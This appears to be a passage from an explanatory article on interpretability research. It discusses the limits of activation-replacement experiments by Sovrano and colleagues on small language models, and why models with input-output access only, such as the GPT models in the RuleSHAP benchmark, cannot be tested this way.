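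The experiments cover three models of at most 7 billion parameters and one kind of activation. The researchers didn't intervene on attention, the part of these models that moves information between words, so the search could miss a condition that depends on attention. Intervening only during the answer can also miss a lot. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it found no reliable activations, so the researchers also had to intervene while the model read the sentences.

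Replacement shows that an activation is necessary for an answer, and Sovrano and colleagues don't claim that it is sufficient. To test sufficiency, an analyst would copy the activation's value from a problem where the rule applies into one where it doesn't, and check whether the behaviour follows. Analysts can't run any of these tests on a model if they have access only to its inputs and outputs, as with the GPT models in the RuleSHAP benchmark. The most they can do is change the inputs and check whether the outputs change as the rule predicts.
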